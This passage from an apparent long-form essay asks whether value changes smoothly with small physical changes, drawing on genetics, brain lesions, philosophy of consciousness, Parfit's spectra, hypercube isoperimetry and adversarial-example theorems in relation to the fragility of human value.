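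That selection effect is also visible in larger data. *Integrating 730,947 exome sequences with clinical literature improves gene discovery* (2026) looked at the 1 percent of missense variants that each of three models rates most harmful. People carry these variants at only 16 to 39 percent of the rate expected from mutation alone. Two of the models, AlphaMissense and popEVE, were trained partly on which variants people carry, so their agreement with population data is weaker evidence than it seems. The third, ESM1v, was not, and people still carry the variants it rates most harmful at only 39 percent of the expected rate.

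The newest catalogue, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), scores the predicted impact of all 9 billion substitutions, including those outside genes. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions*, reports that a score of 10 puts a variant in the top tenth and a score of 30 in the top thousandth. Because these scores only rank variants, they can't be used to work out what share is harmful. Even if every mutation were harmless, 9 million would still be in the top thousandth. Kahn also reports that the underlying model can miss effects in enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes.

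These estimates suggest that utility on genomes is approximately Lipschitz if we count pairs, because changing one random letter in a healthy genome nearly always gives a result that is about as good. The conclusion reverses if we count states, as it did for strings with a single decisive bit. Practically every healthy genome has a C at the decisive position in LMNA, so practically every healthy genome is one letter away from a genome with progeria.

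### The constant these cases imply

A fertilised egg has about 6.2 billion letters, counting the sets from both parents. One letter is therefore a distance of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, if distance is the fraction of letters that differ. Suppose that progeria lowers utility by 0.5. This number stands for the illness and the lost decades of life, and has nothing to do with how much the child's life is worth. Then

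L ≥ 0.5 / (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 3 × 10⁹.

A planner whose model has error ε loses at most 2Lε. To keep that below 0.1, ε must be below 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, a tenth of one letter, so the guarantee again holds only if the model gets every letter right. The exact size of the drop in utility hardly matters. Even if progeria lowered utility by only 0.05, one wrong letter would bring the bound to 0.1.

Ordinary reproduction is far less accurate than that. With 75 new letters per child, the bound allows a loss of 75 on a scale that ends at 1, yet most children are healthy. The bound is pessimistic because it treats every wrong letter as the worst possible one. If the errors are random, the average effect is more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that one substitution in 10,000 lowers utility by 0.5 and the others do nothing. Then 75 random substitutions lower expected utility by about 0.004. This low average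 depends on the errors being unrelated to value, and a few children would still suffer a large loss.

### What makes small differences grow

Every cell in the body descends from a single cell, the fertilised egg. An adult has several trillion cells that contain DNA, so a little over forty rounds of doubling are enough to turn one wrong letter in the egg into several trillion copies. *Transgenerational transmission of post-zygotic mutations suggests symmetric contribution of first two blastomeres* (2024) traced this process in a family. Some mutations had arisen when a parent was an early embryo, so only part of that parent's body carried them. The children who inherited these mutations through the egg or sperm had them in 100 percent of their blood cells.

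The later a mutation arises, the fewer cells it reaches. Porubsky and colleagues estimate that 16 percent of new single-letter changes arise after fertilisation, and their measurements imply that these are present, on average, in fewer than half of the cells sampled. The progeria mutation in one skin cell of an adult would usually affect only that cell and its few descendants. Cancer is the main exception, because the mutation makes the cell multiply. The same substitution changes equally few atoms in the egg and in the skin cell, so we can't tell from the physical distance at that moment which one will matter.

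Copying only multiplies a difference, but switches can also turn it into a difference of another kind. For example, a new letter in the gene LMNA activates a splice site, and the protein loses 50 amino acids. The AlphaGenome Atlas helped researchers find a similar case in a patient with epilepsy and brain disease. Kahn reports that a single-letter variant in DNM1 creates a splice site in a version of the gene found only in the brain, which makes the protein 13 amino acids longer. Laboratory experiments confirmed the prediction.

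Biologists often describe a gradual switch with the Hill function, xⁿ/(cⁿ + xⁿ), where x is the input, c is the threshold, and n determines how sharp the switch is. With n = 4 and the input at the threshold, 1 percent more input gives about 2 percent more output. Three such switches in a row, each at its threshold, turn a 1 percent change into one of almost 8 percent. At twice the threshold, a 1 percent change in input changes the output of one switch by only about a quarter of a percent. At half the threshold, it changes the output by almost 4 percent, but the output is then only about 6 percent of its maximum. In percentage terms, this switch amplifies small differences at and below its threshold and shrinks them well above it.

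Chaotic systems, such as the weather, amplify differences almost everywhere. If two states start a small distance δ apart, their distance after time T is roughly

δ · e^(λT),

where the rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If differences double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, and after 30 days a difference is a billion times larger. So if utility has a Lipschitz constant of L for the weather on day 30, its constant for the weather today could be as large as a billion times L. Better measurements help surprisingly little. Measuring today's weather ten times more accurately extends a useful forecast by just 3.3 days.

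The exponential formula holds only while the difference is small, because two weather patterns can't diverge beyond the normal range of weather. A large physical difference also doesn't have to be a large difference in value. A slight breeze today may change which days are wet next month, but this doesn't matter to a farmer whose harvest depends only on the number of wet days, as long as that number stays about the same. Chaos matters more when the outcome depends on a threshold, such as whether a storm hits a city or passes it at sea.

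### What makes small differences fade

Cells repair most damage to DNA before it becomes permanent. DNA has two strands, on which A always pairs with T and C with G, so a cell can use an intact strand to restore a damaged one. Porubsky and colleagues estimate that parents pass on new single-letter changes at a rate of 1.17 × 10⁻⁸ per letter per generation, or about one chance in 85 million for any given letter.

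Many of the changes that get through have no effect. Several three-letter words can stand for the same amino acid, and large parts of the genome seem to tolerate almost any letter. Di and colleagues estimate that 91 percent of mutations in active enhancers are neutral. A second copy of a gene can also make up for a faulty one, which is why people with the sickle-cell change in only one copy don't usually have the disease.

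Neither kind of redundancy prevents progeria. The altered word still stands for the right amino acid, but the change causes harm by affecting splicing. The healthy copy of LMNA doesn't help enough either, because progerin is itself harmful. But the severity of progeria depends at least partly on how much progerin the body makes. *A novel somatic mutation achieves partial rescue in a child* (2016) describes a patient with a second mutation at the same position in some cells, which made the disease milder. Utility might therefore change fairly gradually with the amount of progerin, even though it jumps when the letter changes.

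Noise can smooth out a jump too. Suppose that someone aims for a state x but ends up at x + σZ, where Z is standard Gaussian noise, the random scatter of a bell curve, in every direction, and σ is its size. Someone else aims for y, at a straight-line distance d from x, and has the same noise. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the two expected utilities differ by at most the total variation distance between the two bell curves. Only the direction from x to y matters, because the noise in all other directions is the same for both. In that direction, the total variation distance is the area under a standard bell curve over an interval of width d/σ around its centre. The curve is nowhere higher than 1/√(2π), which is about 0.4. Therefore

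|E[U(x + σZ)] − E[U(y + σZ)]| ≤ d / (σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4 · d/σ.

This works for any utility function between 0 and 1, however jagged, and in any number of dimensions. In the greenhouse whose plants die at one exact temperature, U has no Lipschitz constant. But if the temperature varies around the thermostat setting with a σ of half a degree, the expected value of a setting has a constant of at most 0.8 per degree, so turning the dial by a tenth of a degree changes expected value by at most 0.08. The plants are no safer, because the noise makes value gradual partly by creating a risk of frost at settings that would otherwise have been safe.

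This smoothing is almost useless for information in an error-corrected code. The bound exceeds 1 once d is more than about 2.5 times σ, and a good code keeps the states that represent different messages much further apart than that. Error correction also keeps pushing the system back towards the nearest valid state, so the noise doesn't build up. The atoms in DNA vibrate constantly, but chemical bonds normally hold them in place, and repair corrects most of the exceptions. If a fertilised egg has the progeria letter, the chance that a random mutation will undo it in the next generation is on the order of one in 100 million, so the drop of 0.5 in expected utility is almost unchanged.

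A three-bit code shows how error correction preserves a jump in utility. Suppose utility is 1 if a stored bit is on and 0 if it is off, and noise flips each physical copy with probability 1 percent. With one copy, the expected utilities of storing "on" and storing "off" differ by 0.98. With three copies and a majority vote, the vote is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time, and the difference rises to 0.9994. The code keeps the system away from the steep place in state space most of the time, but does not remove it. When exactly two copies are on, the stored bit counts as "on", and flipping either of those two makes it count as "off".

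### The present state and the history that follows it

Two fertilised eggs that differ only in the progeria letter are equally well off at fertilisation, if an egg can be well off at all. *Why and How Are Infants with Hutchinson–Gilford Progeria Syndrome Born Without Severe Manifestations?* (2025) reports that affected newborns usually have normal height and weight. Growth may slow slightly from two months, and the illness progresses rapidly from about the first birthday, although cognitive development remains unaffected. So the present states of the two eggs have about the same value, but the value of what follows differs greatly.

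Let u(s) be the current value of a state s, and let W(s) be the expected average of u over the history from s onward. If u has Lipschitz constant L and a difference grows by a factor of G(t) by time t, then W's Lipschitz constant can be as large as the average of L·G(t) over that history. W can therefore be extremely steep even if u is smooth. A ten-year-old with hardened arteries and stiff joints has a body that already differs from its healthy counterpart in trillions of cells. The harm is large, but so is the physical distance, and the ratio of harm to distance may be unremarkable.

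Someone could object that a newborn with a fatal illness is already badly off, whatever the child's present height and weight. This objection counts the child's future as part of the value of the present. That makes u the same as W, so we should expect u to be steep.

Anyone choosing what to do needs W, because a mutation in an egg matters for its later effects. W also depends on more than the egg. The same letter shortens life by fewer years where lonafarnib is available, and the sickle-cell letter is beneficial only where there is malaria. One could instead treat whole histories as the states and average the distance between them over time. The two eggs would then begin histories that are far apart, and L could be modest. But a model that overlooked the letter would predict the wrong history, so its error ε would be large, as it was for the reactor when the metric counted a meltdown as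 a big difference.

The genetic cases are therefore strong evidence that W is steep under the Hamming distance, but only weak evidence about u. To find out whether u itself can drop suddenly, we need cases where a small physical change causes harm immediately, as some brain injuries may.

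## Whether losing one part of a mind can remove what matters

A stroke in the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord, can cause a coma within minutes. Progeria was weak evidence about the present value of a state because its harm develops over years. Coma is better evidence because ordinary experience stops almost as soon as the damage occurs.

### Small lesions and large ones

Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, studied 47 people with brainstem strokes, nine of whom fell into a coma. Seven of the nine had damage on both sides of the tegmentum, the rear part of the brainstem. In four, the damage did not extend beyond the pons, the brainstem's middle section. Researchers have since compared 12 brainstem lesions that caused coma with 24 that didn't. According to the review *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*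 (2022), the comatose patients were significantly more likely to have damage in one small area of the tegmentum in the pons. This area is a small part of the brainstem, which makes up about 2 percent of the brain's volume.

Damage to that area may not be enough to cause coma. Zhang, White and colleagues, in *Neuroanatomical Basis of Coma in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, analysed the brain scans of 476 stroke patients, 52 of them comatose. They concluded that coma requires damage to both the brainstem and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. This conflicts with Parvizi and Damasio's finding that damage confined to the upper pons can cause coma. Branches of the same artery supply both regions, so strokes often damage them together, which makes their effects hard to separate. But the thalamus is small too, and Zhang and colleagues found that where the damage was mattered more than its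 volume. Even extensive damage to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, did not cause coma in their patients unless the brainstem and thalamus were also damaged.

Cortical injuries sometimes cause loss of consciousness. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* (2020) compared 16 people who lost consciousness for a long time, 91 who lost it briefly and 64 who never lost it. No single site in the cortex explained the difference. The best predictor was how activity at the damaged site normally correlates with activity in the brainstem.

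At the other extreme, some people do well after losing half of their cortex. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after a major stroke and an operation that took nearly all of one hemisphere out of use. The networks in his remaining hemisphere were more strongly connected to one another than those of 20 healthy people.

Surgeons also treat severe epilepsy in children with hemispherotomy, an operation that cuts the connections of up to an entire hemisphere. According to *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), the patients stay conscious, regain at least some of their sensory, motor and mental abilities, and can report how they feel. A random person would probably fare worse, because surgeons operate on hemispheres that already work badly. They leave the disconnected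 cortex in the skull with its blood supply intact, so most of its atoms stay where they were. Whether a hemispherotomy is a large change therefore depends on whether the metric measures displaced tissue or lost connections.

We can measure distance as the fraction of the brain that an injury destroys or disconnects. Suppose, for illustration, that a lesion of 0.5 percent of the brain causes a permanent coma and lowers utility by 0.8, while losing a hemisphere, about 40 percent of the brain, lowers it by 0.2. Utility then falls by 160 per unit of distance in the first case and by 0.5 in the second, so the size of a lesion is a poor guide to its effect.

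Still, an L of 160 is much smaller than the three billion for progeria. A planner could keep the loss bound 2Lε below 0.1 by getting no more than about 0.03 percent of the brain wrong, or roughly 0.4 millilitres of tissue. But this assumes that the harm builds up steadily as the lesion grows. If losing one last neuron causes the coma, L is far larger. Nobody has watched a human lesion grow neuron by neuron, so arguments about that possibility rest mostly on thought experiments.

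### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines replacing a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the finished silicon brain had no experiences, then experience must have either vanished at a single replacement or faded along the way. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the person's experience would stay exactly the same.

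If experience faded, someone halfway through the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would watch a basketball game and see faint pink where the original person saw bright red. Joe would still judge and insist that the red was bright, because his brain works in the same way as the original person's. Chalmers doubts that a rational, conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience.

This objection applies only if the brain keeps working normally. Chalmers accepts that experience fades when people fall asleep, because their abilities and judgements fade with it. A growing lesion is more like falling asleep than like Joe's case, since nothing takes over the work of the dead neurons. The objection therefore gives no reason to deny that experience fades as a brain is injured.

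Chalmers's case against sudden disappearance matters more for smoothness. If replacing one neuron with a chip could end all experience, someone could turn a whole field of experience on and off by switching between the two. Any breaking point, such as 50 percent silicon, would be arbitrary, and the laws of nature would need a discontinuity unlike any we know of. Chalmers considers the reply that tiny changes have large effects in some physical systems. He answers that even there the effect depends continuously on the cause, and that no combination of continuous dependencies can produce a discontinuous one.

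If he is right, experience passes through intermediate levels as it disappears, but this need not take many neurons. It could all happen within one neuron, as its molecules change. Utility would then be continuous but so steep that L would be just as useless, as with the value of a greenhouse whose plants die over a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree. Chalmers does think it absurd that a few molecules could matter so much, but continuity alone doesn't rule it out. Brains normally tolerate small changes, but that doesn't rule it out either, since most single-letter changes to a genome are also harmless and some are not.

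Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, challenge the assumption that gradual causes have only gradual effects. What often matters about a system, they argue, is where it settles rather than what it does at each instant. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, sets out their example, in which the vividness of experience, H, changes at the rate

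dH/dt = aH + H³ − H⁵,

where a depends on the number of active neurons. If a is just above −0.25, H can settle at about 0.71. If a is just below −0.25, the only value at which H can settle is 0, so experience dies out. An arbitrarily small loss of neurons can therefore change the long-run vividness from 0.71 to 0. Putting back the last neuron would not restore it, because H = 0 remains stable until a rises above 0. In such a system, experience could not blink on and off on demand.

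Mogensen objects that H still passes through all the values in between, and that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this. Both points seem right, but the example still shows that the present value u can be continuous while W, the average value of the history that follows, comes as close to a jump as one likes if the history is long enough. If a falls a hundredth as far below the critical value, the fade takes about ten times as long. Vividness at any fixed time therefore depends continuously on a, and only its eventual level jumps.

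### Whether consciousness has borderline cases

Many philosophers think that consciousness is either present or absent, with nothing in between. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares it to a lamp, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives any light at all. Likewise, a drowsy, confused experience is still an experience.

Simon's argument has two premises. One is that whenever something is a borderline case, some description of it would show a competent speaker why. For example, someone who earns about $200,000 a year may be a borderline case of "rich", and anyone who understands the word can see this from the income. The other is that we can conceive of zombies, beings physically identical to conscious people but without any experience. If so, no physical description can show that a creature is borderline conscious, because we can always conceive of a creature that fits the description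 and experiences nothing. Descriptions of falling asleep or hearing ever quieter sounds don't help, since they are compatible with a definite cut-off.

If Simon is right, then any series of small losses that leads from a conscious person to an unconscious one contains a last conscious state, and the next small loss ends experience. The brain has about 86 billion neurons. If distance is the fraction of neurons that differ, and losing the neuron whose loss ends experience lowers utility by 0.5, then L is at least 43 billion, about fourteen times the figure for progeria. The exact number depends on the metric, but L is very large under any metric that counts one neuron as a tiny change.

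Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that no sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp boundary, or some cases are indeterminate. He sets aside the first two options and argues against the third. On most scientific theories, consciousness depends on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares a piece of information. Baldness similarly depends on the number of hairs, and no single hair makes the difference between bald and not bald.

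A defender of sharp boundaries could point to water, which cools gradually and then freezes. Schwitzgebel replies that many of water's properties change together when it freezes, so that one can cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. If consciousness began like that, memory, attention and brain activity should all change at once. But people falling asleep or going under anaesthesia pass through intermediate states in which these don't all change together. And if consciousness could switch on while almost nothing else in the brain changed, consciousness would seem to make hardly any difference to what people think or do.

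Schwitzgebel grants that rapid transitions may be typical, and denies only that they are always perfectly sharp. This gives modest support to smoothness. If it is indeterminate across a thousand neurons whether someone is conscious, L could be a thousand times smaller than with a sharp line, but it would still be in the tens of millions.

Schwitzgebel thinks borderline states are hard to imagine because people who try are asking for something incoherent. They want to know what such a state is like, but by definition there is nothing it is determinately like. He replies to Simon that we may not fully understand our own concept of consciousness. People in 1500 used the word "gold" successfully without knowing what made something gold, and their intuitions about whether gold had borderline cases may have been wrong. This reply is persuasive if consciousness is an ordinary product of brain processes,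 as Schwitzgebel openly assumes. Someone who takes the possibility of zombies as evidence about what consciousness is may not grant that assumption.

Even if borderline cases exist, we still have to decide what they are worth. Mogensen suggests that as silicon gradually replaces the brain, the statement that the person is having the original, vivid experience could become less true without the experience dimming. If we weight the value of the experience by how true the statement is, utility declines gradually. If we count the experience only while it is determinately present, utility drops abruptly at the edge of the borderline zone, unless that edge is vague too.

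### Whether value fades before experience ends

A sharp end to experience causes a jump in value only if the last experience is worth something. Schwitzgebel describes a visual field that shrinks to a tiny grey dot, which then goes out. He compares this to having one penny, which is definitely different from having none but buys almost nothing. If experience becomes that poor before it ends, value can reach zero smoothly even though experience either exists or doesn't.

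Let q be the richness of an experience, from 0 to 1, ignoring experiences that are worse than none. If utility equals q, it has no jump at 0. But suppose that being conscious at all has some value k. Utility is then k + (1 − k)q when q is above 0, and it drops by k when experience ends. If k is no larger than the slack B that we allow, utility can still be approximately Lipschitz. Simon notes that many people think the moral status of fish, fetuses and patients in a vegetative state depends on whether they are conscious. People who think this status is all-or-nothing and valuable in itself have a reason to make k large.

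Schwitzgebel doubts that the last experience before consciousness ends would be minimal. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. A human brain on the edge of sleep is also still doing complicated things, and nothing suggests that it would produce exactly one speck of experience. But the reply about fading value requires only that experience become poor enough for its value to fall below B.

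Mogensen's view is a more serious challenge, because it allows an experience to stay rich until it ends. If you write a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Perhaps an experience could stay vivid in the same way while the brain activity that carries it degrades. This is easiest to believe about Chalmers's chips, which preserve everything the person can do. But in ordinary drowsiness or dementia, people notice and remember less, which suggests that the content of their experience is getting poorer too.

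So the reply works best for minds that decline slowly. It works less well for brainstem strokes, because even if experience fades as the lesion grows, it fades while the lesion covers very little of the brain. In the illustration above, L was 160 without any jump.

Counting minds raises a similar problem. After a hemispherotomy, the isolated hemisphere shows slow waves like those of sleep, but Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, report that it keeps the activity of a network associated with rest and mind-wandering. Nobody can ask the hemisphere whether it feels anything. If it does, the operation may have turned one conscious subject into two. If the number of subjects is always whole, cutting a single fibre must have changed it from one to two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*,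 argue that the number need not be whole or even determinate. If they are right, a utility function that adds up value across subjects could change gradually as the surgeon cuts.

### Parfit's spectra

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes series of small changes in which everyone remains fully conscious and the question is whether the original person survives. In his Physical Spectrum, scientists replace some percentage of a person's cells, from none to all, with exact duplicates. If the duplicates are exact, the person's body ends up in the same physical state in every case, so a utility function on physical states must value all the cases equally. Some people think that total replacement would be death, but to count it as worse than no replacement, they have to let value depend on history.

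Parfit's Combined Spectrum is a better test of smoothness. In each successive case, scientists replace slightly more of a person's cells and change slightly more of their memories and character. At the far end, they destroy the original body and use new matter to build a replica of the actress Greta Garbo at 30. The original person survives at the near end and, Parfit thinks, clearly doesn't at the far end. So either a few cells and memories somewhere in the middle determine whether the person survives, or in some cases that question has no definite answer.

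Parfit finds a sharp line hard to believe, partly because nobody could ever discover where it was. He accepts that in some cases there is no answer to whether someone is still the same person, but says we shouldn't care much, because what matters is psychological connection rather than identity. This includes shared memories, intentions and traits, and the overlapping chains that such connections form over time. Direct connections come in degrees, so value based on them can decline gradually along the spectrum. Someone who believes that identity is all-or-nothing and that it is what matters has to accept that value jumps when a few cells and memories change.

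Parfit's own theory contains a cut-off. He calls two stages of a life strongly connected if, over any day, they have at least half as many direct connections as almost every actual person has. If we valued only strong connectedness, utility would jump at the halfway mark, even though the number of connections changes gradually. The cut-off would cause the jump, as it did in the yes-or-no summary of Pacific temperatures.

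It also matters whose point of view U represents. For the original person, the far end of the Combined Spectrum may be as bad as death. An impartial observer sees one healthy person at each end and might rate the two states almost equally. The spectrum therefore tests U only to the extent that U gives weight to the survival of particular people.

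## How many small changes lead out of a good state

Whether changing one letter or one neuron matters depends on the details of genomes and brains. A more general question is how common harmful small changes must be if we know only that good states are rare. Most strings of three billion letters are not the genome of anything that could live, so one might expect almost any change to a working genome to ruin it.

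Let a state be a string of n bits, and let A be the set of good strings. If A contains 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ possible strings, a random string is good with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and goodness takes k bits to specify. A single-bit change is an exit if it turns a good string into one outside A.

### Rare sets have many exits

The hypercube is the network in which every string is linked to the n strings that differ from it in one bit. An isoperimetric inequality gives the smallest possible boundary for a set of a given size, as a circle has the shortest perimeter for its area. If we count exits as the boundary, the edge-isoperimetric inequality, in the form given in *Stability versions of Erdős-Ko-Rado type theorems, via isoperimetry* (2016), is

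(number of exits from A) ≥ |A| · log₂(2ⁿ/|A|),

where |A| is the number of strings in A. If A has 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ strings, the logarithm is k, so a good string has on average at least k exits.

A short proof uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a random outcome is. Diskin and Samotij (2024), in *Isoperimetry in product graphs*, build on an argument of this kind by Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart. Pick a good string at random and reveal all but one of its bits. If flipping the hidden bit is harmless, both values are equally likely and one bit of uncertainty remains, but if flipping it is an exit, only one value is possible and none remains. The sum of the remaining uncertainty over all n positions is therefore the average number of harmless changes.

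That sum can't exceed n − k. A random string from A has entropy log₂|A|, which is n − k bits. *Entropy methods in combinatorics* (Samotij, 2026) explains the chain rule, by which this entropy equals the uncertainty about the first bit, plus the uncertainty about the second bit given the first, and so on. Revealing more bits never increases the average uncertainty about another, so adding up the uncertainty about each bit given all the others gives at most n − k. So on average, at most n − k changes are harmless and at least k are exits.

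If one string in a million is good, k is about 20. For strings of 1,000 bits, at least 2 percent of the single-bit changes to an average good string are then exits. The inequality guarantees that half are exits only if at most one string in 2⁵⁰⁰ is good. Diskin and Samotij also cover larger alphabets, such as the four letters of DNA. If it takes k of a genome's n letters to specify goodness, at least 3k of the 3n possible substitutions are exits on average, so the share is again at least k/n.

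The bound is much weaker for changes that affect several positions at once. *On Han- and Shearer-Type Information Inequalities* (Jakhar, Kurri and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for any chosen list of such changes. If the list contains every flip of one or two bits, the paper's simplest bound is an average of at most n(n − k) harmless changes per good string. The list has only n(n + 1)/2 entries, so the bound rules nothing out unless k is at least about half of n.

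### Checklists and parity

Suppose a string is good if its first three bits are on. One string in eight is good, so k is 3. Every good string has exactly three exits, one for each fixed bit, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. This happens only for sets like this one, which fix some bits and leave the others free.

Suppose a string is good if it has an even number of bits on. Half of all strings are good, so k is 1 and the inequality requires an average of only one exit. But flipping any bit makes the number odd, so all n changes are exits. If a string is instead good when its first bit is on, half of all strings are still good, but each good string has only one exit. The rarity of good states therefore sets a minimum for the average number of exits, but the actual average can be anywhere from that minimum to n.

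Sets with close to the minimum number of exits must resemble checklists of fixed bits. Keevash and Long (2017), in *A stability result for the cube edge isoperimetric inequality*, show that if a set's average number of exits exceeds the minimum by no more than some constant, the set nearly coincides with a union of separate checklists, and the number of checklists doesn't grow with n. Ellis, Keller and Lifshitz (2016), in *On the structure of subsets of the discrete cube*, prove a sharper result for sets that are even closer to the minimum. If a set has l more exits in total than the minimum for its size, changing at most a constant times l of its members makes it optimal.

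Some biological sets come close to the minimum. In *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve* (2023), Mohanty, Greenbury and colleagues studied short RNA sequences and a simplified model of protein folding. Here a sequence is "good" if it folds into a particular shape, and robustness is the average share of single-letter changes that preserve the shape. Suppose one in 4,096 RNA sequences of 12 letters folds into some shape. If these sequences were scattered at random, only about one change in 4,096 would preserve the shape, whereas the greatest possible robustness is one half. Mohanty and colleagues found that many connected clusters of sequences with the same shape have exactly the maximum robustness for their size, although this is more common for small clusters than for large ones.

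In *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, Greenbury and Ahnert (2015) offer the explanation that some parts of a biological sequence determine the outcome while others can vary freely. They illustrate this with strings of 16 bits in which the bits up to and including the first "11" determine the outcome and the rest have no effect. The outcome coded by 0011 then occurs in one string in 16, and each of those strings has exactly four single-bit changes that lead to a different outcome. In real sequences, few positions are completely fixed or completely free.

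### An average can hide a safe centre

The inequality concerns the average over all good strings, including those that never occur. In the earlier example of a bit stored as three copies and read by majority vote, a string is good if the vote comes out "on". The good strings are 111, 110, 101 and 011. The first has no exits and the other three have two each, so the average is 1.5, which is above the required minimum of 1 even though 111 is below it.

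With 101 copies, the average good string has about eight exits. Only the strings with exactly 51 bits on, about 16 percent of good strings, have any exits, and each of them has 51. The string with every bit on is 51 changes away from the nearest bad one.

Even an extremely rare set can contain a state that stays in the set after many small changes. Suppose a string of 1,000 bits is good if at least 900 of them are on. Samotij proves a bound on the size of such sets, which implies that at most one string in about 2⁵³¹ is good. The average good string therefore has at least 531 exits, meaning single-bit flips that make it bad, and direct counting gives about 800. But the string with every bit on stays good after any 100 bits are flipped.

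So it matters which good states occur. Suppose strings copy themselves with occasional one-bit errors and bad strings die. Strings with few exits lose fewer descendants and become more common. *Eigenvalues of neutral networks* (2015) therefore measures a population's ability to withstand errors by the principal eigenvalue of the network of good strings. In the three-bit example, this eigenvalue is √3 (about 1.73), which equals the average number of harmless changes per string once the population has settled. The string 111, one of four good strings, then makes up 37 percent of the population, and the average number of exits falls from 1.5 to 1.27.

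Active repair can keep a system much closer to the centre than this. But if a string is good whenever certain bits have fixed values, there is no centre to stay near, because the same number of small changes lead out of every good string. Genomes seem to contain both kinds of structure, since a second copy of a gene protects against many faulty genes but not against the progeria mutation.

### Leaving the good set need not be a catastrophe

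An exit is only a step across the boundary chosen for the good states. In the 1,000-bit example, suppose utility is the fraction of bits that are on, and "good" means a utility of at least 0.9. The average good string still has about 800 exits, but each lowers utility by just 0.001. If distance is the fraction of bits that differ, L is 1, the smallest possible value.

Now let utility be 1 for the same good strings and 0 for all others. The set and its exits are unchanged, but L is 1,000. So we can't judge whether utility is smooth by counting exits alone. We also need to know how much utility falls at an exit.

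Perhaps only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of a city's atoms make a good city. If so, many small changes to a randomly chosen good arrangement would make it no longer good. But many of those changes could turn a city just above the threshold into one just below it, which weakens the inference from the rarity of good states to the fragility of value.

### Why theorems on adversarial examples don't settle the matter

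A different geometric result seems to show that bad states are always nearby. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered very slightly so that a machine classifier gets it wrong. Several researchers have argued that such examples are unavoidable when inputs have many dimensions.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a result of this kind for strings of n bits, where a bad string is one that a classifier gets wrong. If half of all strings are bad, the paper's formula for large n implies that 99 percent of all strings are within about 1.17·√n bit changes of a bad one. For a million bits, this is about 1,170 changes, or 0.12 percent of the string. If 1 percent of strings are bad, the distance only doubles.

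The square root comes from how little the number of bits that are on varies between random strings. For example, a string could be bad if fewer than half of its bits are on. A random string of a million bits has about 500,000 on, with a standard deviation of 500, so switching off about a thousand is nearly always enough to make it bad. This bad set contains every string within some distance of a centre, the string with all bits off. Sets of this shape have the fewest strings near them for their size, so any other bad set that fills half the space is at least as close to most strings.

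This result covers nearly all strings, but if good strings are very rare, they could all be among the 1 percent of exceptions. If goodness takes k bits to specify, the share of exceptions must be below 2⁻ᵏ for the result to apply to any good string, and the bound that Diochnos and colleagues prove for all n then grows to roughly 0.59·√(nk). With n at one million and k at 10,000, this is about 59,000 changes. The theorem then guarantees only that some good string is that close to a bad one, and the edge inequality already implies that some are a single change away, so neither result rules out a safe centre of good strings far from any bad one.

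Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, make the same objection about images. Natural images may be a tiny fraction of everything a network assigns to their class. If they all lie near the centre of the class, the size of the class doesn't explain why small changes fool the network. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves its version of the theorem only for data that are not too concentrated.

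Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a classifier resists small alterations, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This concentration is not sufficient for robustness, since two classes could occupy the same small region. If the regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists.

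Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), using photographs of seeds and food and AI-generated images, each at several resolutions. The classes did occupy exponentially small volumes, but the theoretical lower bound on the chance of an adversarial example fell below zero, so it was useless. Adversarial examples still became easier to make as resolution increased. One network compressed its inputs as a defence, and the average squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90 percent of the seed images fell by more than three quarters between the lowest and highest resolutions. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

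These experiments are also only indirect evidence about human values. An altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so when a network misclassifies it, the sharp boundary is in the network's classification, not in people's.

### A few steep directions and many flat ones

Counting exits treats every change as harmless or harmful. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a graded alternative in an exchange with Alex Turner about the fragility of value. Start at a state where utility is as high as possible and approximate utility nearby by a quadratic function. In suitably chosen directions, the loss is

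½(λ₁v₁² + λ₂v₂² + … + λₙvₙ²),

where vᵢ is how far the state moves in direction i and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. (The λs are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, with their signs reversed.) If λᵢ is 2, moving by 0.1 costs 0.01. If λᵢ is two millionths, one can move by 100 for the same cost.

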